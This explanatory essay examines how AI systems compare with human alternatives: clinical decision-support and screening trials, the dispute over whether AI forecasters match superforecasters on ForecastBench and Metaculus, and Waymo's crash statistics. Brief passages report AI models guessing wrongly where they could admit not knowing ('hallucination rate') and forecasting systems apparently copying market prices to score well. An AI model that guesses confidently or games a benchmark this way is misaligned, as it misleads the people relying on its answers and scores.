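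The figures Korom and colleagues report imply that treatment errors fell from roughly 57% of visits to 50%. But in the trial that followed, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients, so most errors had no effect that the trial could measure. Many infections clear up whether or not the clinician chose the best drug, and a poor follow-up plan does not harm a patient who recovers.

Even if every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, cutting errors by 12.7% would only reduce failures from 2.0% to about 1.75% of patients. The trial was large enough to detect only a halving, from 2% to 1%. Under similar statistical assumptions, detecting the smaller change would take roughly 135,000 patients, close to the 139,000 that trial co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic benefit, but it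 provides almost no evidence about whether the tool prevents one failure in eight.

Better notes can also make care seem to improve more than it did. In both studies, reviewers judged each visit from its written record. A clinician who listened to a patient's chest but didn't record it might appear to have made an error, and a prompt from AI Consult to complete the notes would remove the apparent error without changing the examination. In the trial, clinicians could also copy the AI's suggestions into the record. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence of a difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, although patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics on average, and the AI cost 4 cents per patient.

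A missed diagnosis may also not show up in the trial's final outcome. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow signal flagged his raised heart rate, and Njeri then heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If Njeri had sent the boy home, he might well have got over his cold within 14 days, and the visit would then have counted as a success.

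Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from the AI before the trial, which began in the same network four days after the rollout study ended. During the rollout, the share of visits in which clinicians with AI Consult triggered an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. If the trial assigned some of them to work without the tool, they would have kept those habits, and the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

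### When doctors follow bad advice

Other experiments show the opposite failure, in which people follow the system when it is wrong. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had actually written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

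These figures show that expertise only partly protects readers from a system's errors. They don't estimate the harm in practice, because no hospital would keep a system that was wrong on 30% of cases, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. Training may not give full protection either. In another experiment, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when researchers planted serious errors in a language model's advice. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

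A system can mislead its users when it fails to flag a problem. Ten British mammogram readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median share they caught was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. Readers may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image is normal. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

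Reliance on AI might also weaken the skills that doctors need when it is switched off. A study of 19 experienced Polish specialists in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, compared procedures done without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a drop of 6.0 points, 1.6 to 10.5). The comparison covered the three months before and the three months after, and nobody was randomised, so differences between the patients may explain the drop. If the decline is real, an AI system will look better in later trials that compare it with doctors who have grown used to having AI.

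### Where the advantage survived

AI improved breast screening results in routine use. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them look for suspicious areas. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group (ratio 1.29, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.51), and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

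Finding more cancers doesn't guarantee that fewer dangerous ones are missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, because the upper limit of the interval was an 18% increase. The result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

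Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would have been about 78% (6.4 / 8.16).

Adding the cancers found at screening to the interval cancers gives about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of tumours, so unless the difference is due to chance, about 1.2 per 1,000 women had tumours that would have stayed hidden through the follow-up period without AI. Finding these tumours early helps if they would later have become dangerous, but some may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

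A larger British trial is now under way. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that it will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether software can replace the second of the two radiologists. With more than six times as many women as MASAI, the trial could measure differences in rare outcomes much more precisely.

Sánchez describes similar successes elsewhere. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer developed cancer. At four stroke centres, software that detected blocked arteries on scans and alerted the team shortened the time to clot removal by about 11 minutes.

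These tasks are narrow, and the software points to something a doctor can check. A radiologist can look again at a marked area in seconds. Checking a proposed diagnosis for a patient with ten symptoms takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided, so doctors have little basis for deciding when to accept it over their own judgment. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis that no trial has tested directly. It fits the results and would explain why a more accurate chatbot might not help doctors much more than GPT-4 did.

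In breast screening, it also mattered less whether the software persuaded radiologists. The software itself determined how many of them would read each mammogram, so much of the reduction in work did not depend on anyone accepting its advice.

The results differ partly because the researchers chose to measure different things. The screening and colonoscopy trials measured how many cancers or growths doctors found, which is close to what the software does. Neither has shown that patients live longer. AI Consult also succeeded on a similarly close measure, errors in the notes. But the choice of measure can't explain the trials of GPT-4 and Prof. Valmed, which also used a close measure, the quality of doctors' diagnoses, and found little or no improvement.

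Test scores still matter because a system has to be accurate before it can help anyone. Epic's first sepsis model did poorly in outside tests, and coaching its users would not have made its alarms reliable. One could also argue that if doctors waste good advice, the system should decide alone. That has worked for at least one narrow task. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, under the conditions in which clinics would use it, an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it, with no specialist checking its decisions. A hospital that wanted MAI-DxO to diagnose without a doctor would need the same kind of trial, with the system questioning patients who may leave things out.

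## Better than which alternative, and on which measure?

An AI system's lead can grow or disappear depending on what it is compared with. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for example, had a much larger lead over doctors who couldn't look anything up than over doctors who could. The same issue was central to a public dispute in 2026 over whether AI had caught up with superforecasters, people who have forecast unusually accurately in tournaments. That summer, the leading AI forecasters seemed about level with the superforecasters on one test and narrowly behind a team of professionals on another. They were also not clearly better than a market price that anyone could look up.

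### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

The dispute is mostly about ForecastBench, a live contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* A program writes 250 of them, called dataset questions, from templates and public statistics. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the month before 27 December 2025. The other 250, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms where people are already betting on or estimating the answer, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

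A program updates the leaderboard each night with the latest results. Dataset questions ask for forecasts at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and each forecast counts once its date arrives. In the design Karger and colleagues published, forecasts on market questions whose outcomes are still unknown are scored provisionally against the latest crowd forecast. A system that agrees with the crowd therefore gets a good provisional score even if the crowd turns out to be wrong.

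In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and a range of AI models answered the same 200 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The general public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

Newer systems have faced new questions, which may have been easier. The institute therefore estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that from the forecaster's squared error:

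Adjusted score = squared error of the forecast − difficulty of the question

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 0.7 and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who gave 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. For the leaderboard, the institute adds a constant that puts these scores back on the usual Brier scale.

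Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model treats each squared error as the sum of the forecaster's usual error, the question's difficulty and chance, and estimates the first two from everyone's results. This allows comparisons between forecasters who never answered the same questions. For example, if the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on the 2024 questions and model B beats model A by 0.03 on the 2026 questions, the method rates model B as equal to the superforecasters.

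That conclusion depends on A staying equally good. But A's knowledge goes out of date, so it does worse on later questions, which makes them look harder than they are and B look better than it is. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the benchmark, the institute limits this effect by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Errors also build up over a long chain of comparisons. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison between the two was extrapolated entirely through the models in between.

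### The July 2026 parity statement

In October 2025 the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

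The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to review their reasoning and produce a final forecast.

The institute compared each system with the superforecasters by calculating how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate. This probability, the p-value, was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they say two forecasters differ. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

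The institute cautioned that its comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable with time, that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned to bring the superforecasters back for a new round in fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

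### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied the same month. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its arguments without trusting it. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts all date from July 2024. If superforecasters have improved since then, perhaps by using AI themselves, the leaderboard can't show it. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers can now study the question templates and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters.

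Another objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. Karger and colleagues did let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts about halfway through the nine-day exercise, in which each was given 20 questions. But questions attracted only about eight forecasters on average, whereas Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16 and lets them revise as news arrives. The exercise probably understated what a well-organised team can do, though nobody has measured by how much.

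The comparison was also unfair to AI in one respect. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post pointed out that the post compared single models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. This matters less for Cassi, which combines several models.

Good Judgment's third complaint is that many of the questions reward looking up data. This is obviously true of dataset questions, but also of some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new political situations with little data. This is a good reason not to extend the parity claim to such situations, but it doesn't show that AI would do badly in them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville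 (2026) argues that people often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and that an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. De Neufville is a forecaster who thought in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best humans and now works with an AI forecasting company.

Some AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows many entrants the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that Cassi makes its own forecast first, compares it with the market price, and asks a model to reconsider if the two differ a lot. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of its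 0.017 gap with the superforecasters at the time.

Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did only about as well as the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions. The gain on each was also small. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% lowers the squared error of a correct forecast by 0.0064, and one wrong forecast at 100% would cancel the gain from 24 correct ones.

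### Beating the market price

Anyone who wants a forecast on a market question can look up the market price for free. Dominus compared 527 entrants with the market on every resolved market question they had answered. The market significantly outperformed 442 of the entrants. No entrant did significantly better than the market after Dominus corrected for the large number of tests.

The test compared the entrants with the price on the due date, which was ten days more recent than the price they were shown. That made it harder than Dominus suggests in describing the entrants as failing to beat the price they were shown. Across 3,175 questions with both prices, the recent price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. The recent price is still a fair comparator for a system that can search the web, because the system could have looked it up.

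On ForecastBench's published index, where higher is better, an entrant who submitted the older price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, and three quarters of the leaderboard scored no higher. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6.

The institute also runs its own simple models, which have no access to news, on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, hardly better than the 50 they would have got by answering 50% every time. With the price, it was 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by just repeating the price. A high score on market questions can therefore come mostly from the market price.

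### Luck among hundreds of entrants

If 527 entrants with no edge over the market each took a test that 5% of such entrants pass by luck, about 26 would pass. A survey respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made the same point about repeated attempts to beat the superforecasters.

Dominus corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the results called significant. With 527 tests, a lone significant result would need a p-value below about 0.0001. The two lowest p-values were 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters, so neither result was significant after the correction.

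The correction may be too severe, since most of the entrants were clearly worse than the market and had little chance of passing by luck. About 90 could plausibly have been neither better nor worse than the market. Of such entrants, 2.5% would pass the stricter threshold Dominus used, so about two of the 90 should have passed by chance, and two did. But Cassi passed by a wide margin. If the 90 were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one reaching a p-value of 0.004 or lower by luck.

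Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as a benchmark before it had any results, but less well for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi in July because it already led the leaderboard, and some of the questions that put it there were also in the August analysis. A system that led by luck would have been singled out in the same way, so new questions would provide a better test.

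Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is weaker evidence still. Its adjusted score was about 0.005 better than theirs. If the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from Cassi being about 0.02 worse to about 0.03 better. The interval is this wide partly because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved.

### Metaculus's contests with professionals

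Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 AI forecasters ("bots") answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, then compared their combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast on the 99. A bot picked only because it had been lucky would probably lose its advantage on the 99.

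Metaculus has now run six such contests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
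| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The professionals won all six, but the last two were so narrow that they are weak evidence of who is better. If the teams were evenly matched, the professionals would still win both a quarter of the time.

The result also depends on whether the contest is between teams or individuals. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately on the 99 spring questions, nine of the top ten were professionals, although the professional and bot teams had been nearly level. The best single bot scored −4.5 against the professional team, well below the −1.3 of the ten bots combined. But adding more bots eventually hurt, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1 in the summer contest. By then the professionals' individual lead had also shrunk, to six of the top ten places.

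AI looks better in another Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup. It is open to everyone, and on 20 August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first. The contest has many entrants and, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on who finishes first. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

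### "Not distinguishable" is not "equal"

Claims tend to get stronger as people repeat them. In July, Alexander thought the best bots and the best humans were too close to tell apart. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) claimed that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing the institute's statement of likely parity.

A test that finds no significant difference may be too small to find one. Three questions, for example, are too few to distinguish any two forecasters statistically. To show that two forecasters are equal for practical purposes, the tester has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that tolerance. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a one-sided version, designed to rule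 out a rise of more than 20% in missed cancers.

Suppose an AI system's Brier score is 0.003 worse than the superforecasters', with a 95% interval from −0.010 (AI better) to 0.016 (AI worse), and a difference of up to 0.005 counts as parity. The AI might be clearly better, clearly worse or about the same, so the result doesn't establish parity. The table compares this result with three others.

| 95% interval for AI's score minus the humans' | Significant difference? | Equal within 0.005? |
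|---|---|---|
| −0.010 to 0.016 | No | Unproven |
| −0.002 to 0.004 | No | Yes |
| 0.001 to 0.004 | Yes, AI is worse | Yes |
| 0.007 to 0.013 | Yes, AI is worse | No |

In the third row the AI is almost certainly worse, but by too little to matter. If the measured difference in the first row stayed at 0.003, a finding of parity would require narrowing the interval from ±0.013 to ±0.002, which would take about 42 times as many questions.

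A tolerance of 0.005 is fairly strict. Bastani and colleagues estimated in October 2025 that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so 0.005 is roughly four months of progress. The institute's July announcement set no tolerance. Its p-value of 0.41 means the data gave little reason to think Cassi and the superforecasters differed, which is weaker than showing that they were equal.

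Metaculus's results show why a score near zero can be misleading. The spring interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, which would barely count as parity with a tolerance of 5 points, a quarter of the gap in mid-2025. The summer score was closer to zero, but its p-value of 0.935 implies a much wider interval, from about −6.5 to 6, which would not count as parity. Nor does that p-value mean there is a 93.5% chance the teams were equal. The tolerance in this example was chosen after seeing the intervals, so it can't be used to establish parity. Metaculus also warns against reading the spring result as a tie.

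### Choosing a fair comparator

The right comparison for a buyer is with the best alternative they could realistically use. On a question with an active prediction market, that is usually the market price. A government facing a major decision could hire a team of superforecasters. For someone who is just curious about a news story, the alternative is a guess. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, while a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. If the two are equally accurate, most people would be better off with the AI.

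Both sides should also answer the same questions, as they did in Metaculus's contests and in ForecastBench's original round in 2024. They should have the same information too. If an AI can search the news, the people should be able to, and if one side can see the market price, the other should too.

Equal tools and time are harder to define. An AI can read 200 web pages in minutes, so people limited to the same number of minutes would be certain to lose. It is more informative to give each side the time and tools it would have in practice, as long as the tester reports the cost. For many forecasters, those tools now include AI. De Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and check their analysis, so an expert working without AI is becoming a less realistic comparison.

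In a trial of 50 doctors, GPT-4 alone far outscored the doctors, but those who could use it did hardly better than those who couldn't. That is a reason to test people using the AI as a separate group. A forecasting contest between people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI would show whether a person improves the AI's forecast or makes it worse. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work, and such a contest could test whether that helps.

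Good Judgment has proposed a new competition with questions from real decision-makers, several question formats and time horizons, and forecasts that participants can update. This format would address most of Good Judgment's objections. To settle the dispute, the organisers would also need to include the market price as an entrant and publish a tolerance before the first forecast.

### What the score rewards

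Even with a fair comparator, the choice of measure can change who wins. In Metaculus's spring contest, the professional team did better on 64% of the questions, but the bot team won many of its questions by larger margins, so the average scores were close. ForecastBench's overall score gives market questions as a group the same weight as dataset questions, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions. Weighting every question equally might produce a different ranking.

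The scale matters less, but it can still confuse people. In 2026 ForecastBench switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A perfect forecaster scores 100%, and one who always answers 50% scores 50%. The change of scale did not affect the rankings, but it moved the projected date of parity from March to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

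Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their two-year-old forecasts hadn't changed. According to Dominus, the constant that ForecastBench adds to adjusted scores had risen because the average market question had become harder. Comparing the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would put the humans ahead by nearly four points, but on the August leaderboard Cassi led by one point.

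Outside forecasting, many tests count only correct answers, so a wrong guess scores the same as admitting ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

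A model with a higher rate of wrong guesses may still answer more questions correctly. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, giving about 18 wrong answers. Another answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, giving 2 wrong answers. The first is more accurate, but the second is the better choice if each wrong answer does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers probably do that much harm when a system advises patients on drug doses, but probably not when it suggests ideas for a novel.

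## How much evidence is enough when failures are rare and systems change?

A tester needs only an afternoon to measure how often a chatbot guesses wrong, because wrong guesses are common. Fatal car crashes are so rare that a driverless car could go millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. By the time its developer has collected enough miles to tell which is safer, the software will probably have changed.

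### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what a clean record proves. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a long clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

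p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n cases can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 cases can't show that. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same bound requires 460 cases without a failure.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this to self-driving cars. US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial and setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

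Even a good system would often fail this test. A system exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for one that is twice as safe and 74% for one that is ten times as safe. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20%, rather than showing that it is no worse than the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

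### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Most of those miles came from running a public taxi service, so Kalra and Paddock were right that this much evidence would not exist before release. The company doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small to judge them.

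It reports on crashes that are less severe instead, whoever was at fault. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction corresponds to three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right. The interval for all injury crashes is narrower, about 79% to 85%.

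| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle hitting rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The human figures depend on several adjustments, including one for unreported crashes. People often don't report crashes to the police, whereas federal rules require driverless-car companies to report every injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

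Waymo also counts human crashes only in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and 80% of a robotaxi fleet's miles are downtown. The fair human benchmark is 4.2 crashes per million miles (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1), even if the city's average is only 2 because most people drive in the suburbs. The mileage data don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

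### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers in another way. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that only 22% would have been reported, including doubtful cases. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

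Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate in both comparisons, but the size of the gap can differ a lot. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated at IIHS. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while IIHS used the average for the whole urban area. The two rates also cover different years. If IIHS's rate is corrected for unreported crashes in the same way, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is about 64% lower than the human rate instead of 90%. Waymo's weighting is sensible for a taxi service, and the company publishes the data needed to reproduce it, but a good deal of its lead in San Francisco depends on that weighting.

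Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as those drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

Injury comparisons are also difficult because robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes with police-reported human ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of Waymo's lead, because its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less common.

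The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model classify crashes from these descriptions and checked its answers against separately recorded facts. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies framed the crashes. IIHS's researchers relied on the same kind of description, though they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

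Comparisons based on insurance claims don't rely on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one that the insurer Swiss Re produced with Waymo, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. It found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than for recent models with modern driver assistance. Because several methods support the same conclusion, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers on city streets. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the evidence doesn't show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober driver.

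### Other operators

No comparable evidence exists for Waymo's competitors. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in IIHS's study, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that was a high rate without knowing how far its cars drove.

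Jang partly got around this by comparing how often automated vehicles hit the car in front with how often the car behind hits them. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because every two-car rear-end crash involves one car that hits and one that is hit. For driverless cars it was 0.12. Excluding the dominant operator, it was 0.14, but the interval for this smaller group ran from 0 to 0.45. Other companies' cars may be good at avoiding the vehicle ahead, but they could still crash more often than human drivers overall.

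Claims about driver-assistance systems need separate treatment. Products such as Ford's BlueCruise require a person to watch the road and take over when necessary, so their safety record reflects the combined performance of the driver and the software and can't show how the software would do alone.

### One driver in thousands of cars

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but cars running the same software have the same habits and blind spots, unlike human drivers. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026.

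In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. Federal regulators said every recalled car had the fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

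Suppose 1,000 identical cars each pass the same 30 construction sites without a mistake. Treating these as 30,000 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the failure rate. But if identical cars nearly always do the same thing at the same site, the test contains only about 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. Testing the cars at new sites would improve the bound much more than sending more cars past the same ones.

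Shared faults also concentrate harm in time. A thousand drivers who each make one mistake a year make about three a day between them, whereas a fleet with one shared fault might have no failures for months and then hundreds in a day when a new type of road sign appears. Even if the yearly totals were the same, hospitals and emergency services would find the second pattern much harder to handle.

### When an old result stops applying

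Waymo's published crash rates don't cover freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison, and the IIHS study excluded them too, so neither could have revealed the risk at the construction closures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to its freeway rides in California in 2026. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the incidents near the Route 101 site involved no collisions or injuries. They would therefore not have appeared in its crash rates even if those had included freeways.

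Software updates cause a similar problem on familiar streets. Most of Waymo's published figures pool all its software versions, because dividing the miles among them would make the results less certain. If an update made the cars worse, the pooled figures might not show it for a while because they include the older miles. Old results can also be too pessimistic about a newer version, as outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model were about its second. METR's follow-up trial showed how quickly new coding tools can make even a careful experiment out of date.

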